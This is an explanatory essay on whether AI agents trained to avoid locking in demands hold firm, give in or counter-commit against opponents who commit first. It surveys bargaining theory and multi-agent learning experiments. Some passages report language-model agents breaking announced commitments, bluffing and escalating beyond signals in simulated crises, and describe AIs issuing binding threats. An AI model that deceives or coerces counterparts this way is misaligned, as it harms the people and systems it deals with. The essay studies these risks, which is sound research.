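# Does restraint about commitments, learned with cooperative partners, survive opponents who commit first?

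## What commitment restraint is, and why an ultimatum tests it

Commitment restraint is an AI agent's trained disposition not to lock in a demand or threat before deliberating. The term draws on bargaining theory, where a commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices that the other side can observe. AI agents, which are programs that act in pursuit of a goal, may come to bind themselves more firmly than people can, for instance by altering their own code or by handing a negotiation to a second program with fixed instructions that others can inspect. An agent that binds itself too early can end up in a conflict that neither side wanted, but holding back risks letting its counterpart commit first.

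How an agent handles a counterpart who commits first depends partly on the partners it practiced with. An accommodating counterpart makes moderate offers, adjusts to the agent and never locks in a position. A committed counterpart has locked in a demand or threat before the agent chooses. Restraint doesn't hurt an agent's results with accommodating counterparts, so the agent can learn restraint without learning what to do when it does hurt them. That happens when the agent faces an ultimatum, which is a demand presented as final, with no deal or a penalty if the agent refuses.

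### Why anyone would give up options

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gave the classic account. A buyer values a house at $20,000, the seller knows it, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 does little, since the seller can expect the buyer to give way. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him. The seller, who can see the bet, must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

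The bet works because it is both irrevocable and visible to the seller. A seller who has not heard of it will keep haggling, and the buyer will have given up flexibility for nothing. A seller who can easily reach the third party can offer a modest sum for the buyer's release, so the bet no longer binds the buyer. An ultimatum is only a statement, which may be backed by a commitment or may be a bluff, and the recipient often cannot tell which.

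*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several agents. It also distinguishes unconditional commitments ("I will demand 80") from conditional ones ("I will cooperate if you do"). Commitment restraint mainly concerns commitments that are both unilateral and unconditional. These are the easiest to make, since an agent needs only some way to shape its own incentives or options.

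*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) sets out a game-theoretic model of commitment, called a commitment game, which has two phases. Each player first picks a subset of its available actions, then must choose an action from that subset. A player that picks a subset with only one action has locked in. A restrained player keeps the full set until it has thought the matter through.

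### The commitment race

Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. If each side knows the other's true limit, the first firm offer settles the matter, because the other side can only take it or leave it, and taking it is better than no sale. Schelling next had the parties bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible positions. Schelling noted that a party who knows the other cannot recognize his commitments becomes aware that "only his own restraint can avert stalemate".

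Kokotajlo (2019) applied the argument to AI in *The Commitment Races problem*. The post uses "consequentialists" in a deliberately narrow sense, for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. If a threat leaves such an agent with a choice between a bad deal and a disaster, it takes the bad deal. It will also threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. In Kokotajlo's words, consequentialists are both "bullies" and "cowards", at least where the stakes are high enough to outweigh the damage to their reputation.

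When two such agents interact, each gains by binding itself first, because whichever agent learns of the other's commitment before choosing will adapt to it. An agent is first in this sense if it binds itself before learning, or working out by reasoning, what the other has done, regardless of which acted earlier in time. So an agent can gain by committing before it has thought about its counterpart, which is also when it knows least. This is the commitment race, in which each agent does better by committing early even though the agents as a group would do better to learn more first.

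The race turns destructive when both sides commit without knowing what the other has done and their demands clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives an example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finishes checking. Each AI could avoid this by adding an escape clause that drops its demand if it discovers a clash. DiGiovanni points out that an AI might refuse to include one because a counterpart that can read the clause can exploit it by demanding a lot and waiting for it to take effect.

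Good intentions do not remove the danger either. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One takes the fair split to be the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

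People rarely end up in such fights, and Kokotajlo considers the objection that AIs might not either. He replies that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by editing its code, that others could verify it more easily, that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and that concern for reputation might restrain them less. These arguments concern systems that did not exist in 2019, and Kokotajlo said he was unsure how big the problem is. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* takes the opposite view of superintelligent systems. It argues that an agent too simple to bargain with is either too stupid to matter or was created by something smarter, in which case others would deal with its creator. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to expect that the less capable agents that come earlier will avoid the problem.

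Economic theory suggests that how much players commit to demanding depends a good deal on what happens after a clash. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models bargaining in which incompatible commitments destroy whatever the players were dividing. When they play only once, any player who commits demands the whole amount. When they play repeatedly, and the last peaceful division becomes the default for rounds in which neither commits, there are equilibria in which patient players commit to half in almost every period, provided committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. Binding demands can therefore be moderate, but only given a suitable history of play.

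One proposed response to the race is that early AI systems should wait. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a widely held view that people should put off consequential or long-lasting agreements until they know more and have reflected on their beliefs and values. The article itself argues that waiting can make some deals impossible, because they depend on shared uncertainty. Two rivals who do not know which of them will come out ahead may both want to promise the loser a share, but once they know, the winner has no reason to agree. DiGiovanni has the narrower worry that early AIs might hastily make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later. The agenda includes planned tests for models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, or that fail to gather information before a high-stakes choice when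 they have the time and tools.

All of this is a case against committing first. It leaves open what an agent should do when the other side already has.

### Three games

Experiments on the question mostly use a few simple games. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The table below shows the payoffs that *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses, with the agent's payoff first in each cell.

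| | Counterpart swerves | Counterpart goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can commit, one equilibrium is for each to swerve nine times in ten. Swerving and going straight then both earn −0.1 on average, so neither driver gains by changing, and they crash once in a hundred meetings. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and so swerves. If both throw out their wheels, both get −10.

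The Nash demand game, in which two players divide 100 units, is closer to a negotiation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), both players name a share at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

| | Counterpart demands 20 | Counterpart demands 50 | Counterpart demands 80 |
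|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands 20** | 20, 20 | 20, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Agent demands 50** | 50, 20 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent demands 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is stable, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its demand alone. Symmetry is the only basis in the rules for preferring 50-50 to 80-20, so a commitment can determine which split the players reach. In the related ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse it. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

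The Prisoner's Dilemma has a different shape. Each player cooperates or defects, and the usual payoffs are these.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. Repeating the game can let players sustain cooperation. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Against a player that always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses the first round and ties the rest, finishing with 9 to the defector's 14. A player that always cooperates would finish with 0 to the defector's 50.

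In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that answers defection with defection earns 1 in that round instead of 0, so resisting an exploiter benefits it immediately. In Chicken, refusing to swerve for a driver who has no steering wheel leaves the agent 9 points worse off than swerving. Learning to punish defectors is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would refuse an ultimatum at a loss.

### A demand for 80 out of 100

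When the counterpart locks in a demand for 80 of the 100 units before the agent chooses, the agent gets 20 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses. If the lock-in is certainly real and the two will never meet again, accepting is the agent's best response, meaning the choice that earns it the most given what the other side does.

The demand may be a bluff. Let q be the probability that the lock-in is real, and suppose a bluffing counterpart settles for an even split once the agent refuses. Refusing then earns nothing with probability q and 50 with probability 1 − q, an average of 50(1 − q). This beats the guaranteed 20 from accepting only when q is below 0.6. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other demands.

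| Locked-in demand | Accepting yields | Refusing pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.98 |

A greedier demand is thus easier to refuse, because the agent gives up less by refusing.

In practice, q often reflects how much a party would lose by backing down. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta builds a formal model on Schelling's idea that the power to commit comes from this loss. In the example, a counterpart that would recover 50 by retreating to an even split will stand firm only if retreating carries a penalty of more than 50. With a penalty of 30, it would still gain 20 by retreating, so its threat would not be credible.

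There is some evidence about q for today's language models, but it varies widely. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke nonbinding commitments they had announced. Agents built on Meta's Llama broke 98% of them in a game about sharing a restaurant bill and 10% in one about a common resource. If those rates carried over to ultimatums, the first would put q far below 0.6 and the second far above it, for the same model. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models often did more than they had signaled. At middling levels of escalation, Anthropic's Claude did so 70% of the time and bluffed 3% of the time. The models also reasoned openly about commitment in 62% to 85% of games, depending on the model, so one cannot assume that an AI counterpart will be naive about the tactic. Neither experiment involved a lock-in that the other side could verify.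 An agent facing a real ultimatum would have to estimate q from whatever evidence it had.

### What practice with accommodating partners leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what it has observed to what it does. The agent plays and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that led to high scores become more frequent. With enough play, the policy tends toward a best response to the partners it has met. In self-play, those partners are current or past copies of the agent, so the supply is endless, but they show only behavior the agent has itself produced at some stage. The agent can therefore do well with familiar partners and poorly against strangers, a problem called partner overfitting.

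Suppose an agent learns the division game with accommodating counterparts that never demand more than 55. It could learn either of two policies that accept any demand up to 55, one of which would also accept a locked-in demand for 80 while the other would refuse it. In training, both policies make the same choices and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either one. The same problem arises in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With partners that always cooperate, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn 30 over ten rounds, and only a partner that defects would reveal that tit-for-tat can protect itself.

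A few training games against opponents who commit first barely help. If one game in a thousand has an opponent who is really locked in to demanding 80, a policy of accepting earns 20 more in that game than a policy of refusing. That averages 0.02 per game, when an ordinary game is worth about 50, and even this small incentive favors accepting. A developer who adds many committed opponents and scores each game separately will fill the gap in training by teaching the agent to give in.

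Economists found the same gap while studying why people often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated two large populations dividing a pie of 40 pieces. Proposers differed in how much they offered, and responders differed in the smallest offer they would accept. Strategies that earned more than average became more common, while a little noise kept reintroducing every strategy. Standard theory predicts that proposers end up offering a single piece, but in many runs they settled on 9.

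This happens because responders who would refuse low offers lose money only when someone makes one. Once low offers are rare, a responder who insists on 9 earns almost the same as one who would take 1, and random drift can keep enough insistent responders around to make low offers unprofitable. But when drift among responders was weak compared with the supply of low offers, they learned to accept almost anything. With noise of 1% among proposers, the final offer was 9 when responders' noise was 10%, 7 when it was 1%, 3 when it was 0.1%, and 1 when it was 0.01%.

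Gale and colleagues warned against attaching significance to the number 9, and their model has since drawn stronger criticism. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen find that its results come mainly from bias in the mutations, the new strategies introduced by noise. This criticism is relevant to the training gap because when reward does not distinguish between behaviors, something else has to determine what the agent does. In the simulation, that was whatever the modelers had put into the noise.

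In a neural network, random drift is probably the smaller part of it. The same weights produce the response to a demand for 50 and to a demand for 80, so the network mostly extends its responses from familiar demands to unfamiliar ones. It will accept 80 if it has learned to accept whatever its partner proposes, but not if it has learned to settle near the middle. A language model also carries over habits from its training text, which is full of people who stand up to bullies and people who give in to them. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) argues more generally that when developers fine-tune a model, meaning they train a finished model further on chosen examples, they cannot easily present it with the strange situations they most care about, and the training may produce a shallow fix that holds only for the cases they can test.

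Self-play does not always teach submission. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), bargaining agents trained against each other kept some non-credible threats in their strategies, which a perfectly rational agent would not carry out because doing so would leave it worse off. As a result, fair outcomes could evolve. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes ultimatum games in which learning agents took turns as proposer and responder. Agents that gave weight to past experience and future reward generally reached a high level of fairness. In *Learning (Not) To Yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010) found that repeated play between humans moves toward fair or lopsided splits depending on which side yields first. In all three settings, however, the other side was still learning and could lower its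 demands, whereas a committed counterpart has stopped adjusting before the agent chooses.

### The possible results

An agent with commitment restraint can respond to the demand for 80 in three broad ways. It can hold firm, neither committing first nor rewarding the counterpart for having done so. It can capitulate, accepting any locked-in demand that leaves it slightly better off than no deal. Or its restraint can collapse under pressure, so that it makes binding demands or threats of its own. The agent's payoffs in the example are as follows.

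| Response | What the agent does | Lock-in is real | Lock-in is a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding firm | Refuses 80, remains willing to split evenly | 0 | 50 |
| Capitulation | Accepts 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Collapse of restraint | Locks in its own demand for 80 | 0 | 80, if the counterpart then gives way |

The zeros are the mutual loss, in which both sides get nothing. They occur whenever an agent refuses or makes a counter-demand and its counterpart's commitment is real. This can happen even when the agent behaves exactly as its developers hoped.

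The table also shows that an agent maximizing its reward in this single encounter would never simply hold firm, provided that a bluffing counterpart gives way to a binding demand. Locking in a counter-demand then earns 80(1 − q) on average, which is more than the 50(1 − q) from a plain refusal at every q below 1, and more than accepting earns whenever q is below 0.75. The agent would therefore counter-commit below 0.75 and accept above it. The case for holding firm has to rest on what happens outside the encounter: counterparts make fewer such demands of agents known to refuse them, and clashes follow when everyone counter-commits. Several proposed rules for refusing unfair demands are meant to secure the benefits of holding firm without a commitment race.

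Capitulation can be the correct response to an ultimatum. At q = 0.9, refusing earns 5 on average and accepting earns 20, so the agent should accept. At q = 0.3, refusing earns 35 on average, so accepting loses 15. Seeing an agent give in once therefore doesn't show whether it responded to the odds or would have accepted regardless. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary q, tell the agent its value or let the agent learn it, and see whether the agent's behavior changes. An agent that refuses when bluffs are common and accepts when they are rare is making a best response, even when it gives in. An agent that accepts at every q has probably failed to generalize, carrying over a habit from partners whose proposals were always worth accepting.

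Whether an agent is right to accept an ultimatum also depends on whether the counterpart chose its demand in light of the agent's policy. Suppose a counterpart commits to demanding 80 only against agents it expects to give in, and otherwise offers an even split. An agent known to refuse such demands gets 50, and an agent known to accept them gets 20. Accepting is a best response once the demand has been made, but the policy of accepting earns 30 less per meeting than the policy of refusing. Against a counterpart that demands 80 from everyone, the refusing policy gets 0 and the accepting policy gets 20. Judging whether an agent has gone wrong therefore requires knowing what its counterparts could see of it beforehand, which experimenters do not always report.

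### The missing experiment

A direct test would train an agent in commitment restraint with accommodating counterparts, then confront it with held-out counterparts (test opponents that played no part in training) that have locked in a demand. Repeated literature searches, most recently in December 2026, found related work but no such experiment. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) studies language-model agents that settle on an answer too early, and involves no bargaining. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* trains agents to make commitments rather than to hold back from them. DiGiovanni's agenda comes closest in purpose, but it proposes evaluations and simple aids, such as supplying explanatory material in the prompt, and reports no training for restraint.

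The available evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of the question: agents that learned with one set of partners and then met another, agents that kept agreements among opponents that broke them, and language models that faced threats or hard bargaining. Their relevance depends on what the agent had learned, since general cooperativeness is not the same as reluctance to bind oneself. It depends even more on the opponent. Many experiments use greedy opponents that have not bound themselves and can still lower their demands when the agent refuses, so the agent loses much less by refusing than it would against an opponent that cannot back down.

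## Game-playing agents that do well only with familiar partners

Partner overfitting is easiest to measure in simple computer games, where researchers can train the same kind of agent many times and then swap its partners. These experiments show how much worse an agent can do with an unfamiliar partner, and which kinds of training reduce the loss. In most of them, the new partner is rewarded for the same result as the agent and differs only in skill or habit. A smaller number of experiments pit agents against unfamiliar opponents who gain at their expense, which is closer to facing an ultimatum.

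### Swapping partners between training runs

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced joint-policy correlation, a measure of how much agents' performance depends on familiar partners. They applied it to independent reinforcement learning, in which agents train together but each treats the others as part of its environment.

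The method starts with several training runs on the same game that differ only in the random seed, a number that determines chance events such as the networks' starting weights. Each run trains a player 1 and a player 2 together. Every player 1 then plays 100 games with every player 2, including those from other runs, and the average combined score of each pairing goes into a grid. Suppose three runs produce these scores.

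| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run A** | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| **Player 1 from run B** | 15 | 27 | 9 |
| **Player 1 from run C** | 21 | 15 | 33 |

Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal and average 30. Pairs of strangers fill the other cells and average 15. If D̄ is the mean of the diagonal and Ō the mean of the rest, the proportional loss is

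R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

which here is (30 − 15) / 30, or 0.5. Meeting a stranger costs these players half their combined score.

Lanctot and colleagues ran the test in three small games. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the opponent twice with a beam, which sends them back to a starting position. In gathering, players collect apples. In pathfind, both players score when both have reached their destinations.

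| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, second map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, third map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

For the second map, losses calculated from the published averages are closer to 61% before the remedy and 13% after it. The losses in laser tag grew as the maps got larger and players saw a smaller part of them. Gathering and pathfind showed almost no loss, presumably because players hardly need to coordinate in those games.

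All these agents had the same rules, rewards and amount of practice, and nobody had designed the strangers to be difficult. Yet on the third map, agents paired with strangers lost more than two thirds of their score. This complicates any test of commitment restraint, because if an agent does badly against a committed counterpart it has never met, the reason could be the commitment or the unfamiliarity. To separate the two, an experimenter would also have to test the agent with unfamiliar counterparts that remain accommodating.

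The remedy, policy-space response oracles, builds up a pool of policies for each player, starting with one that acts at random. The algorithm estimates how well each policy does against each of the other side's policies, and uses the results to set a mixture, which is how often each policy plays. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. Every policy keeps some minimum probability of playing, so each new policy trains against old opponents as well as the latest one.

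Training each new policy from scratch is slow, so for the games above Lanctot and colleagues used a faster version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. The table gives its results with ten levels. On the third laser tag map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five, so the last five levels reduced it very little. In some games, the more flexible players scored lower with the partners they had trained with. They scored 18.72 instead of 20.15 on that map, and 90.15 instead of 108.73 in pathfind.

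In a bargaining game where players can lock in a demand, this procedure could produce committed opponents without anyone adding them by hand. Once the pool contains policies that accept a demand for 80, locking in that demand is a best response to them. But the next policy would train against the lock-in and learn to accept it, so the method could prepare an agent for committed opponents by teaching it to give in.

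### Cooking with strangers

Most later work on unfamiliar partners uses a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and a score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the version that others have followed, described in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchen layouts require different kinds of coordination, from staying out of each other's way to passing ingredients across a counter.

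Self-play had already produced agents that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without ever practicing with people. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent does better than it expected against a weaker one. In one of their examples, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When the players share a score, an agent that counts on its partner's best move can end up with the worst result available. In the matching example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

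This second weakness appears in the demand game even though the players' interests conflict. An agent that demands 50 because its partners have always settled near the middle gets nothing against a counterpart committed to demanding 80.

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained with one another in a population of three, and agents trained with a network that imitated recorded games between people. They built a second network from separate recordings and used it as the test partner.

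The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves. Paired with the test model of a human, they struggled to match an agent that merely imitated people, and the agent that had practiced with a human model did much better. Part of the drop came from the modeled human being a weaker cook, since even an agent trained with the test model itself scored less than self-play agents did with their own copies. But the self-play agents also scored well below that agent with the same partner, and the partner's lack of skill cannot explain that difference.

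The pattern was weaker with 60 real people. The agent that practiced with a model of human play outscored both rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect the gap narrowed because people work out an agent's habits and adjust to them, which the test model could not do.

Some of that adjustment looked like yielding. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play and population-trained agents usually expected everyone to go around in one direction. When a person came the other way, they would "keep colliding until the human gives way". The agent trained with a human model sometimes kept to its own route and sometimes followed the person's. These observations are informal, but they show that an agent can get its way without intending to bully, just because it has never learned an alternative. An adaptable partner gives way to that rigidity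 much as it would to a commitment.

Overfitting could therefore make an agent stubborn as easily as submissive. A restrained agent might refuse a demand for 80 because it had learned only to demand about 50. In a single game, this would look the same as holding firm. Researchers could tell the two apart only by varying the probability that the opponent's commitment is a bluff.

The study also had some hostile partners, but Carroll and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. In many games, people hardly tried to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. With these games included, the agent trained with a human model still did significantly better than the population-trained agent, but its advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Excluding these games makes sense in a study of teamwork, but they might have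 been more informative about ultimatums than the games that were kept.

### Practicing with partners of every skill level

Training with a human model requires recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided this requirement with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, so that each could develop its own habits, and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze these versions and trained a new agent with a randomly chosen one as its partner in each game.

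The less skilled versions were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of partner the agent had not met before.

| Test partner | Full method | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

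When the agent practiced only with experts, it lost more than half its deliveries with the human model and nearly all of them with untrained partners. Varying the size and design of the partners' networks recovered some of the loss, but did not help further when the agent already practiced with the less skilled versions. The number of partners mattered less. Increasing it from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the human model from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

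In a study with 114 people, teams that included the new agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a jointly trained population or with a model of human play. People also preferred the new agent as a partner. Testing with people matters because models of human play are imperfect substitutes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that these models do not cover the full range of what people do in the same kitchens.

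Freezing the partners makes the agent flexible. A partner that is still learning might do some of the adapting, but a frozen one never changes its policy, so the agent has to do all of it. This is harmless in a shared kitchen, where nobody profits from the agent's willingness to go around the other way, but in the demand game the same training could produce a negotiator that any opponent can pressure into concessions.

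Later methods have widened the range of training partners. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) rewards variety within the training population. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agents outscored those of earlier methods both with unfamiliar agents and with models of human play. Partner overfitting in this game now has workable solutions, at least when the partner shares the agent's goal of serving soup.

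"Unseen" has a narrow meaning in these studies, however. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains its agent with 16 partners of varied style and skill, then tests it with a separate population generated by the same procedure. The test partners are new individuals of a familiar kind, so success with them is weak evidence about how the agent would handle a new kind of counterpart, such as one that locks in a demand. The same caution would apply to a language-model negotiator trained against a single counterpart and tested with slight variations of it.

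### Strangers who play hawk

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested agents with strangers whose interests could conflict with theirs. Melting Pot is a collection of games, mostly for about eight players, with more than 80 test scenarios. Agents can practice in a game as much as their developers like, but they meet the strangers only in the test. Their score is their average reward, excluding what the strangers earn.

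Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms to train both self-interested agents, which maximized their own reward, and prosocial agents, which maximized the group's average reward. The prosocial agents practiced with others like themselves, so they resemble agents trained with accommodating partners, but only partly, because maximizing the group's reward is different from being slow to make binding demands.

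One of the games is a version of Chicken, in which a dove swerves and a hawk goes straight. Two doves get 3 each, and two hawks get 0. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. Before confronting one another, players walk around a map and collect green tokens for dove or red tokens for hawk. The proportion of each color they hold sets the weight of that strategy in their play, so an agent with three green tokens and one red plays dove with a weight of 0.75. Against a pure hawk, it gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5, while the hawk gets 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75.

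Collecting tokens is a weak kind of commitment. Leibo and colleagues describe a player as "more committed" to a choice the more tokens of that kind it holds. But other players cannot see its inventory, though they can watch what it picks up, and it can undo the commitment by collecting the other color. Yielding hurts a player beyond the lower payoff, because whoever earns less in an encounter leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps.

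The table gives the range of scores across the three algorithms. The last column gives scores for agents trained directly in the test scenario, as a rough guide to what was possible.

| Situation | Self-interested agents | Prosocial agents | Trained in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| With familiar partners | 12.5 to 15.6 | 22.3 to 24.7 | – |
| Three hawks join five agents | 8.4 to 11.9 | 10.8 to 11.2 | 14.1 |
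| One agent joins seven doves | 70.2 to 76.7 | 21.2 to 33.7 | 98.9 |
| One agent joins seven opportunists | 13.2 to 14.1 | 7.0 to 7.7 | 14.3 |

When hawks arrived, the prosocial agents lost more than half of what they had earned among themselves, and the self-interested agents lost between a quarter and a third. Both kinds then earned about the same, so the prosocial agents lost the benefit of their better cooperation but did not end up clearly worse off than the self-interested agents.

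The scores do not show whether the prosocial agents yielded or fought, but there is some indirect evidence that they yielded. In the Chicken scenarios where agents did not outnumber the strangers, the strangers earned far more with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the extra cooperators, whom the strangers could either work with or exploit.

The test also rewards yielding. According to the scenario description for the visiting hawks, agents should avoid meetings between two hawks, so an agent should play dove against a hawk or stay away from it. An agent that played hawk to discourage future hawks would get a lower score. An agent can therefore capitulate and still score high in this scenario, so a test of whether it holds firm would have to record its choices as well as its reward.

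The opportunists more closely resemble the opponents that make commitment races worrying. They had trained among committed hawks and doves and learned to seek out players who were collecting dove tokens, then play hawk against them. Their aggression therefore depended on how they expected the other player to respond. Against the opportunists, self-interested agents earned about as much as they did with familiar partners, but prosocial agents earned about a third of their usual score and roughly half of what the self-interested agents earned.

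This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that habits learned among cooperative partners can attract exploitation. But the self-interested agents are not a good model either. They earned much less when playing with each other than prosocial agents did, and they took far more from a population of pure doves. Neither kind of agent both cooperated well with its own group and protected itself from opportunists, and holding firm would require both.

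The Prisoner's Dilemma in the same collection gave a similar result. Prosocial agents earned 18.6 to 22.8 with one another and 6.2 to 6.6 when two defectors joined six of them. Self-interested agents earned about 7 either way, because they cooperated little even with one another.

### Stubborn partners and invaders

Melting Pot's nearest equivalent to bargaining is Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to agree but prefer different agreements. If both choose Bach, one gets 3 and the other 2, and if both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. In two of the scenarios, a single agent joins a population that always makes the same choice, so it can go along or earn nothing.

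Most agents did not match players who always made the same choice. With familiar partners, the agents earned between 7.8 and 10.8. Among players who always chose Bach, two of the self-interested algorithms earned 8.3 and 8.9, but the third earned 1.9 and the prosocial agents earned 0.6 to 1.9. An agent trained in that scenario earned 14.9. Among players who always chose Stravinsky, none of the agents earned more than 2.3, while one trained in that scenario earned 6.5. Accepting the less favorable agreement would still have earned them 2 each time.

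Agents do not reliably give in to an unfamiliar, stubborn partner. Here they mostly failed to reach agreement, as when an agent demands 50 from a counterpart locked in at 80. Leibo and colleagues attribute the prosocial agents' low scores to overfitting, because these agents had learned only cooperative strategies among themselves. However, the players who always chose Bach had not committed in response to the agent and were not trying to exploit it; they had a single habit that differed from the agent's.

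A game called Territory: Rooms tests agents against aggressive strangers. Nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming the walls around them. They can all do well by staying put, but any of them can break through a wall and remove a neighbor from the game. The strangers had become fairly aggressive after training alongside agents that were rewarded for attacking. Leibo and colleagues warn that agents may learn to divide the rooms peacefully and lose the ability to defend that division.

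The best self-interested agents earned 236.3 with familiar partners and 186.4 when one aggressor joined eight of them. A single agent of the same type among eight aggressors earned 27.3, and the other types earned between 4.3 and 15.3. An agent trained in that situation earned 273.4, so training with peaceful partners had left much unlearned. The missing skill may not have been firmness, since the best plan, according to the scenario description, is often to let the aggressors fight and then claim the areas they have emptied. An agent can also stop an invader by force, but refusing a counterpart that is really locked in doesn't stop it and loses the deal for both sides.

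*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did better in several games, including the new versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is hard to claim that cooperative training is a handicap in general. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that a successful agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to circumstances.

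The enlarged collection also shows that some low scores reveal little about an agent. In Territory: Inside Out, five players move inward through a maze of walls and must quickly settle where one player's territory ends and the next begins. One scenario puts a single agent among four aggressors. Even agents that trained directly in it for a billion steps did no better than agents acting at random. An agent with commitment restraint would probably fail there too, but almost any other agent would as well, so we could learn nothing about its restraint from the failure.

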